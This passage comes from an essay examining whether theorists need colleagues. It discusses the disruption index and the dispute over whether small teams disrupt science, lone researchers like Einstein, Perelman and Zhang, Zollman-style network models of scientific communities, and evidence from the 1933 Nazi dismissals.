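The effect is harder to interpret because the Soviet collapse allowed mathematicians to emigrate as well as making Soviet papers available. Émigrés may have joined Western teams. Competition from them also affected how much American mathematicians published, and may have made collaboration more attractive. But Agrawal and colleagues found the effect outside the United States as well, so émigrés at American universities are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

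This is probably the best evidence that theorists can need collaborators for reasons unrelated to equipment. It supports the returns claim rather than the survival claim, since mathematicians in the affected subfields could presumably have kept working alone, though less well. It also concerns how much there is to know in a field, not how many people work in it. If Jones is right, a young theoretical field with little to learn should manage with very small teams, and should need larger ones as it succeeds and there is more to learn.

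### A measure of disruption

Small teams might still differ from large ones in the kind of work they produce. The disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith introduced in 2017, is an attempt to measure this from citations. If later authors cite a paper and ignore the sources it built on, the paper seems to have displaced those sources. If they cite it together with its sources, it seems to have developed them. The index is

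D = (n_i − n_j)/(n_i + n_j + n_k),

where n_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, n_j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one reference, and n_k is the number that cite at least one reference but not the paper. D ranges from −1 for a purely developmental paper to 1 for a purely disruptive one.

Suppose that five later papers cite a paper but none of its references, two cite both the paper and one or more of its references, and three cite one or more of its references but not the paper itself. D is (5 − 2)/10, or 0.3. The index does not measure importance, since a paper with a single citation scores 1 if no later paper cites its references.

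In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans calculated the disruption index for more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Small teams scored higher in all three. As teams grew from one author to fifty, the average paper fell by 70 percentiles in the disruption ranking. Their 2017 preprint, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, reports that single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the most cited 5 per cent, but 72 per cent more likely to write one in the most disruptive 5 per cent. Small teams also drew on older and less popular sources, and waited longer for recognition.

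The fall in percentiles makes the effect look larger than it is, because most papers have a D very close to zero and a tiny change moves a paper past millions of others. When Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist, each extra author lowered D by 0.00018. Going from one author to ten would lower it by less than 0.002, on a scale from −1 to 1.

In the same analysis, about a third of the effect disappeared when the researchers compared papers by the same scientist, which suggests that scientists who work in small teams tend to do different kinds of research. More than 60 per cent remained after they also adjusted for topic, using the words in titles and abstracts. They acknowledge that this may miss differences between one scientist's projects. For example, a physicist might publish a model alone and then join a large team to test it. The two papers would share an author and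 a topic, but one would be theory and the other experiment.

Their own illustration has this problem. The disruptive paper is a theoretical one by Bak and colleagues on self-organized criticality, the tendency of some systems to settle into a state where a small disturbance can set off a large avalanche. The developmental paper describes an experiment in which Davis and colleagues used sodium atoms to produce a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted long before. The two papers received similar numbers of citations, but later authors usually cited the Bak paper without its predecessors and the Davis paper with them. The difference may have more to do with whether a paper proposes an idea or realizes one than with team size.

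Wu and his co-authors separated theoretical papers from others on a small scale in their 2019 study. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) lists a comparison of 1,502 theoretical articles with 2,756 methodological ones among that study's checks, and AcaWiki's summary of the study reports that the result held for both theoretical and empirical articles. If so, small teams do not score higher merely because theorists work in them. But the theoretical sample is very small compared with the 42 million articles in the main analysis, and methodological papers are a poor substitute for experimental ones. The check gives no reason to think that small teams matter more in theoretical work than elsewhere.

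Wu and his co-authors wanted funders to support small teams, but they found that among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government agencies, those by small teams were as developmental as those by large ones. They suggest that reviewers may prefer safe proposals, that applicants may write proposals to suit reviewers, or that small teams may stick to a funded plan they would otherwise have abandoned.

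### The dispute over the index

Critics of the index have focused on how it depends on reference lists. Suppose the paper with a score of 0.3 had also cited two popular textbooks. One of the five papers that seemed to cite it alone also cites a textbook, and ten other papers cite a textbook but not the paper. Now n_i is 4, n_j is 3 and n_k is 13, so D falls to 0.05, although the paper's contribution has not changed.

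*The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2023) points out that reference lists have grown steadily longer, which pushes the index towards zero. This makes comparisons between decades unreliable, along with comparisons involving anything else that has changed over time, such as team size. Missing data can push scores the other way. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, no later paper can appear to cite its sources, so D equals 1 as soon as anyone cites the paper. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst and colleagues, 2024) attributes the apparent decline of disruptive science to errors in the data. Such errors would also distort comparisons between teams if papers with missing references more often have one author.

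The result also depends on who chooses the citations. In patents from 2009, Wu and his co-authors found that disruption fell with team size when they used applicants' citations, but rose when they used those added by patent examiners. They preferred the applicants' citations because examiners tend to cite competing inventions rather than the ones an inventor built on. That is reasonable, but researchers also cite papers for many reasons, and nobody sorts their citations in this way.

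Petersen and his co-authors returned to team size in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024). After they adjusted for reference-list length, citations and year of publication, larger teams had slightly higher disruption scores. Lin, Li and Wu reproduced this result but attributed it to counting citations for only five years. They argue that papers by small teams take longer to find readers. When they used the same statistical model but counted citations for ten years or more, small teams scored higher again. They found the same reversal between the five-year and twenty-year scores of 676,831 papers, all from 2005, so differences in the papers' ages do not explain it.

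Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, studied 47 million papers and found, as Wu and his co-authors had, that disruption scores fell with team size. They then randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of single-author papers. Scores now rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years or thirty, so the length of the citation window cannot explain this more recent disagreement.

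This procedure may overcorrect. When Huang and Xie delete a reference from a paper, a later paper that cited both the reference and the original paper may now appear to cite only the original paper, which raises D. They delete more references from larger teams' papers, including sources those teams built on. Huang and Xie treat the exercise as a diagnosis of the index, not as an estimate of the effect of adding authors.

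They also propose replacing D with the one-reference disruption index, or 1D. They calculate a paper's disruption relative to each of its references separately and take the average, so that a longer reference list doesn't automatically lower the score. Average 1D rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested both indices on work that experts had honoured. A randomly chosen Nobel-winning paper had a 98 per cent chance of scoring higher than an ordinary paper on 1D, compared with 73 per cent on D. On D, *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year usually scored lower than ordinary papers.

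Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, reply that the average hides a paper's effect on its most important source. Suppose a paper extends one famous work and also cites four obscure ones that nobody else cites. Ten later papers cite both the paper and the famous work, and ten others cite only the famous work. D is (0 − 10)/20, or −0.5, which correctly marks the paper as developmental. On 1D, the famous reference also gives −0.5, but each obscure one gives +1, so the average is 0.7.

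The sodium experiment by Davis and colleagues follows this pattern. It extended an earlier success with rubidium. Its D is −0.55, but its 1D is +0.61. Lin, Yang and Wu examined 511 Nobel-winning papers and found 107 with a negative D. All but one of those had a positive 1D.

Huang and Xie also define a version of 1D that gives more weight to highly cited references, which could partly answer the objection. In the example with four obscure references, the weighted score is about −0.26, which again marks the paper as developmental. But their results on team size use the unweighted version, so the objection applies to those results.

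The prize-winning papers are also weaker support for 1D than they appear. Experts honour papers that develop an idea as well as papers that displace one, so an index can rank prize-winners highly without distinguishing between the two kinds. Lin, Yang and Wu show that ignoring the sign of D, which treats strongly developmental and strongly disruptive papers alike, is enough to make it much better at identifying Nobel-winning work. They also prove that a reference can lower a paper's 1D below zero only if it has more than half as many citations as the paper itself. A very highly cited paper will therefore tend to have a high 1D whether or not it displaced earlier work. Since larger teams receive more citations, this alone could make 1D rise with team size.

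Lin, Yang and Wu make a fairer comparison, between papers with the same number of references (20, 30 or 40). Teams were still more likely than single authors to write papers in the most developmental 5 per cent, especially teams of ten or more. That supports half of the original claim, that large teams develop existing ideas. It does not establish the other half, that small teams disrupt them, because large teams could also produce more of the highly disruptive papers. The second half therefore remains in doubt, and would be a weak basis for keeping theoretical teams small.

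### Remote teams and conceptual work

The number of authors may also matter less than how they work together. The blog post *Small teams disrupt?* (2026) describes a preprint in which Bili Zheng and Jianhua Hou argue that team size has mostly been a proxy for the structure of the collaboration.

Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, used 20 million papers and 4 million patent applications to compare teams whose members worked in different cities with teams in one place. In every field and period, and at every team size, remote teams were less likely to make breakthroughs. Their members were also less likely to share conceptual tasks, such as thinking of the idea and designing the research. Lin, Frey and Wu suggest that these tasks depend on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into writing.

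If this is right, distance could hinder theorists more than experimenters, because more of a theorist's work is conceptual. Experimenters in two cities can agree on a protocol and send each other data, but two theorists who are still looking for the right definition have little to send and may need hours together at a blackboard. Theorists would then have reason to want colleagues nearby as well as a wider field, although shared notation should make distance matter less once they have settled the definitions.

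Lin, Frey and Wu's result calls for caution, partly because they were looking for disruptive ideas and the doubts about how to measure disruption apply here too. People may also choose remote partners for different kinds of projects, such as those that combine data from several places. Finally, the study compares remote teams with local ones, whereas a theorist with no suitable colleague nearby has to choose between a remote partner and none. For that theorist, a remote team could still be much better than working alone, even if it is worse than a local team.

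### Colleagues who are not authors

Team size also leaves out everyone who helped without becoming an author. Huang and Xie's paper would count as the work of a team of two, but they thank Lingfei Wu and Dashun Wang, who co-wrote the study they were criticizing, for comments and for details of how to calculate the index. In *Small Teams Think Deep*, Wu describes how he worked with the data artist Eleanor Lutz on ways to draw citation networks, but she is not one of the 2019 article's three authors.

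The contrast between authorship and contact with colleagues may be much greater in philosophy. Philosophers nearly always publish alone, yet Kenna and Berche's threshold is higher for philosophy and theology than for applied mathematics, possibly because philosophers depend heavily on colleagues who read their drafts, object to their arguments and are named only in the acknowledgements.

Even a high disruption score for a single-author paper is evidence that other people were working in the field, since the score depends on later authors who cited the paper. The score does not show whether any of them helped find the idea or correct it before publication. Letters, drafts and memoirs are better evidence of that than author lists.

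## Lone researchers and the benefits of isolation

Albert Einstein published special relativity alone in 1905, while working at the patent office in Bern. About a century later, Grigori Perelman and Yitang Zhang, mathematicians who kept largely to themselves, each solved a famous problem. Such cases are a large part of why people think theorists need few colleagues. But theoretical work includes conceiving an idea, proving or deriving the result, checking it, and developing it into something others can use, and a person who does one of these alone may depend on others for the rest.

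### Einstein and his friends in Bern

Einstein had no academic post in 1905, but he had people to talk to. When he moved to Bern in February 1902, he already knew Conrad Habicht, a future teacher of mathematics and physics (*Conrad Habicht 1914 Manuscript on Special Relativity*, 2026). The two formed a discussion club with Maurice Solovine, a philosopher. They named it the Olympia Academy to make fun of learned societies (*Albert Einstein's close friends and colleagues from the Patent Office*, 2012).

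It is hard to tell how much the club contributed to relativity. Habicht left to teach in another town in 1904, and by March 1905 Einstein was urging him by letter not to forget the Academy. In a 1952 letter, Solovine recalled that the club had read *La valeur de la science*, a 1905 book by the mathematician Henri Poincaré, but he left it out of the reading list he published in 1956. *Henri Poincare Saint Louis Lecture of 1904* (2026) notes that the 1952 letter alone cannot show that they read the book before Einstein finished his relativity paper.

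The evidence about Michele Besso, an engineer at the patent office, is better. Einstein was trying to reconcile the principle that the laws of physics are the same for everyone in uniform motion with the principle that light always travels at the same speed. He did so by accepting that two observers can disagree about whether distant events happen at the same time. According to an account of his 1922 Kyoto lecture cited in *Lorentz, Poincare, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity* (2025), Einstein grasped this solution after going home from a discussion with Besso in about mid-May 1905, and told Besso the next day that he had completely solved the problem. The theory was complete within five weeks, according to *Einstein Chases a Light Beam* (2012).

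Einstein gave the lecture 17 years after the event, but he also thanked Besso in the 1905 paper for "several valuable suggestions". He later called Besso the best sounding-board in Europe. *Albert Einstein's Methodology* (2012) reports that the historian Alberto Martínez objects to this description because Besso himself thought it understated his part. Einstein evidently derived the theory and wrote the paper alone, but discussion with at least one other person helped him conceive the theory.

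Einstein needed more help to extend relativity to gravity. Special relativity used mathematics he already knew, but the new theory required a geometry of curved spaces that he had not learned. He turned to Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician and former classmate. Their joint theory of 1913 had all the ingredients of general relativity except the correct field equations, as Sauer (2013) explains in *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity*. Besso came to Zurich that year and worked with Einstein on solving the joint theory's equations. This fits Jones's argument that theorists need collaborators when a problem requires more knowledge than one person has.

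### Perelman and the Poincaré conjecture

The Poincaré conjecture concerns three-dimensional spaces that are finite and have no edge. It states that if every loop in such a space can shrink to a point, the space can be stretched and bent into a three-dimensional sphere. Richard Hamilton planned to prove it using the Ricci flow, an equation that gradually evens out the curvature of a space, much as heat spreads through metal. *Perelman, Poincare, and the Ricci Flow* (2008) cites papers by Hamilton on the flow from 1982 to 1999. The main obstacle was that part of a space could pinch off before the whole became round.

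Perelman overcame this obstacle in three preprints, posted in November 2002, March 2003 and July 2003. John Morgan and Gang Tian describe each preprint's contribution in *Ricci Flow and the Poincaré Conjecture*. The first introduced the main techniques. The second extended them to Ricci flow with surgery, in which one cuts out a region that is pinching off, caps the holes and restarts the flow. The third gave a shortcut to the Poincaré conjecture that avoided part of the argument for Thurston's more general geometrization conjecture.

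Perelman found the decisive arguments alone, but he was carrying out a strategy that Hamilton had spent two decades developing. He had also held research posts at American universities in the early 1990s, so he did not learn the subject in isolation.

Other people did much of the checking. Kleiner and Lott's *Notes on Perelman's papers* (2006) set out to supply the details missing from the first two preprints. Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published an account of more than 300 pages in 2006, and Morgan and Tian wrote theirs as a book. Verification took more than three years after the first preprint. The proof would still have been correct without these three pairs of mathematicians, but everyone else would have had much less reason to believe it. Few people did this work, but few others could have done it, and they too relied on a field that had studied the Ricci flow for twenty years.

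### Zhang and the gaps between primes

In May 2013 Zhang, then a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. Nobody had previously proved this for any fixed bound. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs differ by 2.

Zhang's approach extended a method that Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had developed by 2005. It starts with a pattern of numbers, such as n, n + 2 and n + 6. If the pattern contains more than one prime on average, over many suitably weighted values of n, then for some n it contains at least two, which differ by at most 6. No one can yet prove that the average exceeds one for such a short pattern. Longer patterns are easier because they offer more chances of a prime, but they are wider, so they give a weaker bound on the gap between primes. Goldston and his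 co-authors needed a stronger estimate of how evenly primes are distributed than anyone could prove. Zhang proved one that was strong enough for a very long pattern.

Zhang did not try to find the best bound. A group of mathematicians took up that task as Polymath8, one of a series of open online collaborations. The Polymath projects began in 2009, when Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to help prove a theorem in combinatorics. The participants had a proof after six weeks and nearly 1,000 comments. The prime-gap problem suited this way of working because Zhang had already divided it into stages. One person could improve the estimate for the distribution of primes, another could work out how short a pattern it allowed, and a third could search by computer for the narrowest pattern of that length.

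*Bounded gaps between primes* (Green, 2014) records the results up to early 2014. The collaboration reduced the bound from 70 million to 4,680. Late in 2013, James Maynard and Terence Tao found a much simpler proof that gave 600, and a second Polymath project built on it to reach 252. The participants later reduced the bound to 246.

The collaborators reduced Zhang's number by a factor of about 15,000, but this does not make their contribution larger than his. Going from no bound to 70 million required an idea that specialists had failed to find, while most of the later improvement came from refining his argument. Maynard found a new method without working from Zhang's proof, which seems to support the view that individuals find new methods and groups refine old ones. But Tao, a leading member of Polymath8, independently found essentially the same method, so belonging to a large collaboration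 did not stop him from thinking of something new.

### The missing failures

Andrew Wiles worked for years in near secrecy on Fermat's Last Theorem. Few people would know of him, Perelman or Zhang if they had failed. Histories of science leave out nearly everyone who worked alone on a hard problem and got nowhere, so a list of successful loners cannot show whether isolation raises or lowers the chance of success.

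Suppose that 10,000 mathematicians work among colleagues and 100 of them make an important discovery, a rate of 1 in 100. Two people working alone also make one each. If 1,000 people work alone, their rate is 1 in 500, and isolation looks like a serious handicap. If only 100 do, their rate is 1 in 50, twice the rate for those with colleagues. We therefore can't tell from the two successes whether isolation helps without knowing how many people worked alone.

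A better estimate would start with people whose results nobody yet knew. Researchers could take everyone who completed a doctorate in some branch of mathematics in certain years, and use letters, seminar records, acknowledgements and co-authorship to measure how much contact each had with other specialists over the next ten years. They would have to follow all of them, including those who left research, and ask experts to grade the work without knowing who wrote it. Even this would not settle what isolation does, since weak researchers may be isolated because nobody hires them, and very confident ones may choose to work alone.

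Some group failures are on record. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) reports that several Polymath projects in mathematics started well and then stalled, as obstacles seemed insuperable and participants' attention fell "below critical mass". The projects may have stalled because too few people remained, or people may have left because the problems had become too hard. The stalled projects still had some value because all the work was public, and a later paper used ideas from one of them, on a conjecture about where the hottest point of a triangle lies. When a lone mathematician gives up on a problem, her partial results usually go unpublished.

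The sociologist Randall Collins came to doubt that many important philosophers worked in real isolation. For *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), he mapped the ties between philosophers in ancient Greece, China, India, Japan, the Islamic world and Europe, and ranked the philosophers by how much attention later historians gave them. Those with the highest rank tended to have more ties to other notable philosophers, as teachers, pupils, friends or rivals. Descartes, for instance, spent two decades in the Netherlands, away from the philosophers of Paris, but argued with many of them by letter through his friend Marin Mersenne. Collins found very few important thinkers with no such ties, among them Wang Chong in first-century China and Ibn Khaldun in the fourteenth-century Islamic world. He also thought that philosophers define their positions against one another, and that there is room for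 only about three to six lasting schools at a time.

Collins's study is a useful corrective to the image of the solitary genius, but it has a selection problem. Historians look harder for the acquaintances of a famous philosopher than for those of an obscure one, so fame makes a person appear better connected. Pupils also preserve and promote their teacher's work, so an equally good philosopher without pupils may have left nothing for historians to rank. And a tie to a pupil who arrived after the teacher's main work was finished is not evidence that the teacher needed help with it. Collins's maps are therefore stronger evidence that ideas need a network to survive than that people need one to conceive them.

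### How less contact could help

Researchers may sometimes do better by knowing less about one another's results. The best-known argument for this is a model in the philosopher Kevin Zollman's 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, which builds on earlier work by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

In Zollman's introductory example, four medical researchers choose between an old treatment and a new one, which is in fact better. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and each uses the treatment she thinks superior, so only the last two try the new one. By bad luck, both get a result that is more likely if the new treatment is worse (probability 0.6) than if it is better (0.4). If all four hear both results, even the most optimistic researcher changes her mind. She started with odds of 0.66/0.34, or 1.94,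 and each result multiplies her odds by 0.4/0.6, so the two results lower them to 0.86, a probability of 0.46. All four now prefer the old treatment, and because they learn nothing about the new one by using the old one, they never discover their mistake. If the optimist had heard only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56 and she would have tried the new treatment again.

Zollman simulated larger groups with random initial beliefs. The old method succeeded 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. In each round, every agent tried her preferred method 1,000 times, then used Bayes's rule to update her beliefs on her own results and those of her neighbours. A run ended when everyone had gone back to the old method or everyone was more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new one was better. He compared three networks, running each 10,000 times at every group size.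 In a cycle, agents sit in a ring and see only the results of the two beside them. A wheel adds links between one agent and all the others. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results.

Agents in the cycle found the better method most often and those in the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. Zollman then tested every network of three to six agents in which information could reach everyone, and again found that those with fewer links were usually slower and more reliable. An unlucky run of results reached only part of a sparse network, so somebody was likely to keep trying the new method long enough to correct the error.

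The agents in the cycle are not really isolated, because each has two neighbours and good news eventually reaches them all. Zollman recommends limiting information only so far as the network stays connected. His result therefore supports having scattered researchers who hear of one another's work slowly, but not a theorist who has no field at all.

### How narrow the effect is

Zollman thought that sparse networks would be more reliable whatever the difference between the two methods' success rates. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated his simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the advantage often vanished. With ten agents and 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage was less than two percentage points once the new method succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and there was no advantage at 52.5 per cent or more.

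Zollman's agents have to decide whether the new method's success rate is 50.1 or 49.9 per cent, so in 1,000 trials they expect either 501 successes or 499. Chance typically moves the count by about 16, so a single batch of results provides almost no evidence and can easily mislead. If the choice is between 52.5 and 47.5 per cent, they expect 525 or 475 successes. Misleading batches are then much rarer, so the agents have little need for the protection of a sparse network.

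A larger community also reduced the benefit of isolation. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12 per cent of runs and the cycle in all of them, but the complete network took an average of 20 rounds and the cycle 1,977. This result matters more for the question of critical mass than the original effect does. Even when the evidence is very weak, a field with enough people can share everything and almost never go wrong, because somebody will usually have results good enough to keep the better method in use. The model therefore gives a reason to want many researchers in a field, and suggests that isolation is most useful where there are few.

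Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that less contact helps only when the problem is hard for the community because it has few members, collects little data at a time, or is comparing theories of nearly equal merit. Even then, they add, there are better remedies. A community can preserve variety without ignoring anyone's data if some stubborn researchers keep testing an unpopular theory, or if it has a rule that nobody should abandon a theory before collecting a certain amount of evidence.

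### Experiments with groups of people

Laboratory experiments on groups have given conflicting results. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for good solutions to a complex problem. People who could see others' solutions did better on average than people who searched independently. Groups in which information spread quickly also did better than groups in which it spread slowly, although earlier models predicted the opposite for this kind of problem.

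Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found the reverse with 180 data scientists. In each of eight trials, two groups of 10 or 20 people looked for the best set of variables to include in a statistical model. Everyone in the first group saw the group's four best solutions, while everyone in the second saw only the solutions of four fixed neighbours. After the first round, the average solution was 69 per cent better in the first group. But by the end, the second group had found the better solution in all eight trials. It had also found the best possible solution in four trials, which the first group did not manage in any.

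One likely reason for the difference is what people do with the information they receive. Brackbill and Centola's participants could only copy a neighbour's model or make small changes to their own, and the software undid any change that made their model worse. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic showed in simulations that either kind of network can perform better, depending on how people choose whom to copy.

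Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, draw a distinction between copying and collaborating that is more useful for theory. They simulated 16 agents looking for the highest point on a rugged landscape, where each agent could see only nearby points and some others that matched its own skill. A copying agent moves to the position of its most successful neighbour. A collaborating agent stays where it is and learns which promising steps its neighbours can see from there. When agents only copied, a line in which each had at most two neighbours did better than a fully connected group, and the best solution found by a connected group was worse than the best its members would have found alone. When agents only collaborated, the fully connected group did better.

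The model's inventors compare collaboration to Einstein's conversation with Besso, who considered the problem from Einstein's point of view rather than giving him a finished theory to adopt. A theorist may therefore benefit from avoiding fashionable approaches while still talking to people who will criticize her own approach. Someone who withdraws from a field escapes the pressure to copy others but also loses the chance to collaborate.

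Occasional contact may be a reasonable compromise. *Collective minds* describes an experiment by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd in which groups of six tried to discover a series of virtual chemical compounds. Groups that worked as three pairs and exchanged members twice got further than groups in which all six worked together throughout.

Whether isolation helps also depends on how one measures success. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment in which at least one member found the best solution in 44.1 per cent of trials when groups did not communicate, compared with 33.3 per cent when they communicated fully. The average member, however, did worse without communication. In mathematics the best result usually matters more than the average one, since one correct proof is enough for everybody. But other mathematicians have to recognize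 that the proof is correct and be able to use it, which they could not do if they never communicated.

### Noisy data and theoretical work

Much of this may not apply to theory. Zollman's agents go wrong because of unlucky data and will correct themselves if they collect more, but it usually takes another reader to find a false lemma. When Vinay Deolalikar claimed in 2010 to have proved that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science, mathematicians examined his argument together online and reached a strong consensus that its errors were probably beyond repair. Zollman's model is no reason to limit contact between researchers who are checking a proof.

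The argument for isolation is stronger when theorists are choosing which approach to pursue. They judge an approach partly by early results, but a few failed attempts may be bad luck. If every specialist hears of the failures and gives up, nobody finds out whether the approach would have worked. Before Zhang's proof in 2013, experts had tried and failed to obtain a finite bound from the method of Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım. Perhaps Zhang persisted because he was not in daily contact with people who had given up. But he also needed to know their published work, and we can't tell from his case alone what he would have done with more colleagues.

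Zollman's agents choose between two methods and know what success rates are possible. Theorists who are still looking for the right definitions have no fixed set of options, and may not agree on what would count as success. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) comes closer to this situation. In its 2,301 simulations, communities of 20 to 200 agents built theories of an artificial world. Agents could judge a theory only by how well it fitted the data they had collected, whereas Louis and Dubova could also test it against the world itself. In communities where agents more strongly preferred to copy apparently successful theories, the best theories were worse (a correlation of −0.57), the worst were better (0.36), and the average was almost the same.

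This is a reason not to follow the apparent leader in a field where quality is hard to judge, but only weak support for working alone. The simulated agents overestimated their own theories even when none of them learned from others. The theories were also small neural networks fitted to data, so their errors came from too little or unrepresentative data, not from faulty reasoning.

Too little contact can also preserve errors. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates a dispute between two theories of combustion. The phlogiston theory predicts that a burning substance loses mass because it releases something, while the oxygen theory predicts that it gains mass because it absorbs something. Eight agents could observe only how much gas the substance took up, for which the theories made the same prediction, and eight could observe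 only the change in mass. The agents always told one another what each theory predicted. When they shared only these predictions, the first eight came to favour phlogiston, although the simulated substance gained mass. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

Theorists can be in a similar position when each knows only some of the arguments for and against an idea. One may have a result that makes a definition look promising, and another may have a counterexample that rules it out. The first needs to hear from the second, because working longer on her own result will not reveal the mistake. The second may be the only other person in the field who has thought about the problem.

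## What happened when scientists lost colleagues, equipment or journals

The best evidence on how much researchers gain from one another comes from events that removed colleagues, or brought new ones, for reasons unrelated to anyone's research. Economists have studied several such events, including the Nazi dismissals of 1933, the emigration of Soviet mathematicians in the 1990s and the unexpected deaths of leading biologists. They mostly compare how much people published before and after, which tests the returns claim. Their results for students and whole departments also bear on the survival claim.

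### Why the Nazi dismissals are informative

The British ratings could not show how much researchers benefit from good colleagues, because strong researchers tend to gather in strong departments anyway. A new laboratory may also raise everyone's output at once, which can look as if they had learned from one another. A natural experiment avoids these problems if it changes a researcher's colleagues but not her other working conditions.

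In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger 2009) traces the law's effects on the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who taught at Germany's 33 universities between 1925 and 1938. Within two years the universities had dismissed 13 to 18 per cent of them, depending on the discipline. Losses varied widely between universities. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians, while Hamburg kept all 8. Many posts stayed empty for years, partly because the German states did not want to pay both a new professor's salary and his predecessor's pension.

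Waldinger compared scientists who kept their posts in the affected departments with scientists in departments that had dismissed nobody. Suppose that professors who lost colleagues published 0.50 papers a year before 1933 and 0.40 afterwards, while professors elsewhere went from 0.45 to 0.38. The decline elsewhere was perhaps caused by something that affected the whole country, so the estimated effect of losing colleagues is only the additional decline of 0.03. This method assumes that the two sets of departments would otherwise have changed in the same way. They need not have started out equal, and the affected departments were usually larger and better. Waldinger checked the assumption by repeating the calculation as if the dismissals had happened in 1930, and found no sign that the affected departments were already changing differently.

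### Doctoral students in mathematics

In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger followed 690 mathematics students who took doctorates at German universities between 1923 and 1938. He scored each professor by citations to the professor's papers in leading journals. A professor with two papers from 1925 to 1932, cited 10 and 6 times, scored 2 (16 citations divided by eight years). A department's quality was the average of its professors' scores. A department whose three professors scored 1, 2 and 6 had a quality of 3, which fell to 1.5 if the government expelled the best of them.

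Students did much better with better professors. When a department's quality was one standard deviation higher, a student was 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal (the average was 24 per cent) and 10 points more likely to become a full professor (the average was 19 per cent). Lifetime citations were higher by 6.3 (the average was 11). The chance of having any citations at all also rose, by 16 points, so a few famous students do not explain the increase in citations.

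Mathematicians have no laboratories, so the students can't have suffered from losing access to equipment. But Waldinger adjusted for the number of students per professor, so these estimates concern the quality of the professors rather than their number. They don't rule out that a very small group of excellent professors could train students well. However, a small theoretical field may have only two or three people able to train the next generation, and losing one would do lasting damage.

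Some of the benefit of good professors may have come from patronage rather than teaching. Professors wrote recommendation letters, which Waldinger found very similar to today's, and a letter from an eminent professor could help a student get a professorship even if the professor had taught the student little. Suddenly losing a supervisor is also disruptive in itself, so the harm from the dismissals may be greater than the benefit of having a good professor in ordinary times.

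### Professors who kept their posts

Good professors do a lot for their students, but Waldinger found no sign in any of the three disciplines that they also help their colleagues. Professors who had lost colleagues, even excellent ones, went on publishing about as much as professors elsewhere. The published version of *Peer effects in science* (2012) concludes that even very high-quality scientists did not affect the productivity of their local peers.

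He could separate the number of colleagues from their quality because some departments lost people of below-average quality, which reduced their numbers but raised their average quality. Neither change had a detectable effect. The table gives the main figures from the 2009 version. Its third row gives the largest benefit from a one-point rise in the average productivity of a scientist's colleagues that is consistent with the data at 95 per cent confidence.

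| | Physics | Chemistry | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share dismissed in 1933–34 | 13.6% | 13.1% | 18.3% |
| Average publications a year | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.33 |
| Largest possible gain in publications a year | 0.03 | 0.017 | 0.035 |
| Fall in output after losing an average co-author | 13% | 16.5% | no estimate |

The largest possible gain is about 6 per cent of average output in physics, 1 per cent in chemistry and 11 per cent in mathematics. The evidence against a benefit from local colleagues therefore looks weakest in mathematics, although one point is also a larger share of average output in a discipline where people publish less.

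Waldinger also examined theoretical physicists separately, because some experimenters might have taken over the laboratories of dismissed colleagues, which would have raised their output and hidden any harm from losing those colleagues. Theoretical physicists and mathematicians had no laboratories to take over, but they showed no harm either. The estimate for theoretical physicists was less precise than the one for all physicists, but the results do not suggest that local colleagues mattered more to experimenters than to theorists, as the usual view of critical mass implies.

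A department may be the wrong unit to study if researchers only talk to colleagues in their own specialty. Waldinger therefore repeated the analysis for smaller groups within departments, such as the experimental physicists. These groups had 3.5 members on average. He again found no benefit, but the estimate for mathematics was much less precise because most mathematicians worked on several subjects.

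The absence of an effect is more convincing because the most likely errors would have made one appear. Professors in the affected departments may have had to teach more, and they worked amid greater upheaval. Both should have lowered their output and made the lost colleagues look more valuable than they were. Waldinger also checked for advantages that could have hidden an effect. He found no evidence that the remaining professors had better chances of promotion, that affected departments had more committed Nazis who might have enjoyed privileges, or that the main research funder compensated them with extra grants.

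These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that group size causes the differences in quality that Kenna and Berche found. If it did, their line for applied mathematics implies that a group shrinking from 17 members to 7 would lose about 40 per cent of its quality per head. But a theorist who has lost her critics might publish as many papers as before, with more mistakes in them. Expert assessors could notice those mistakes, though they would not show up in a count of papers. Waldinger partly allowed for this by weighting papers by their citations, and the results were similar.

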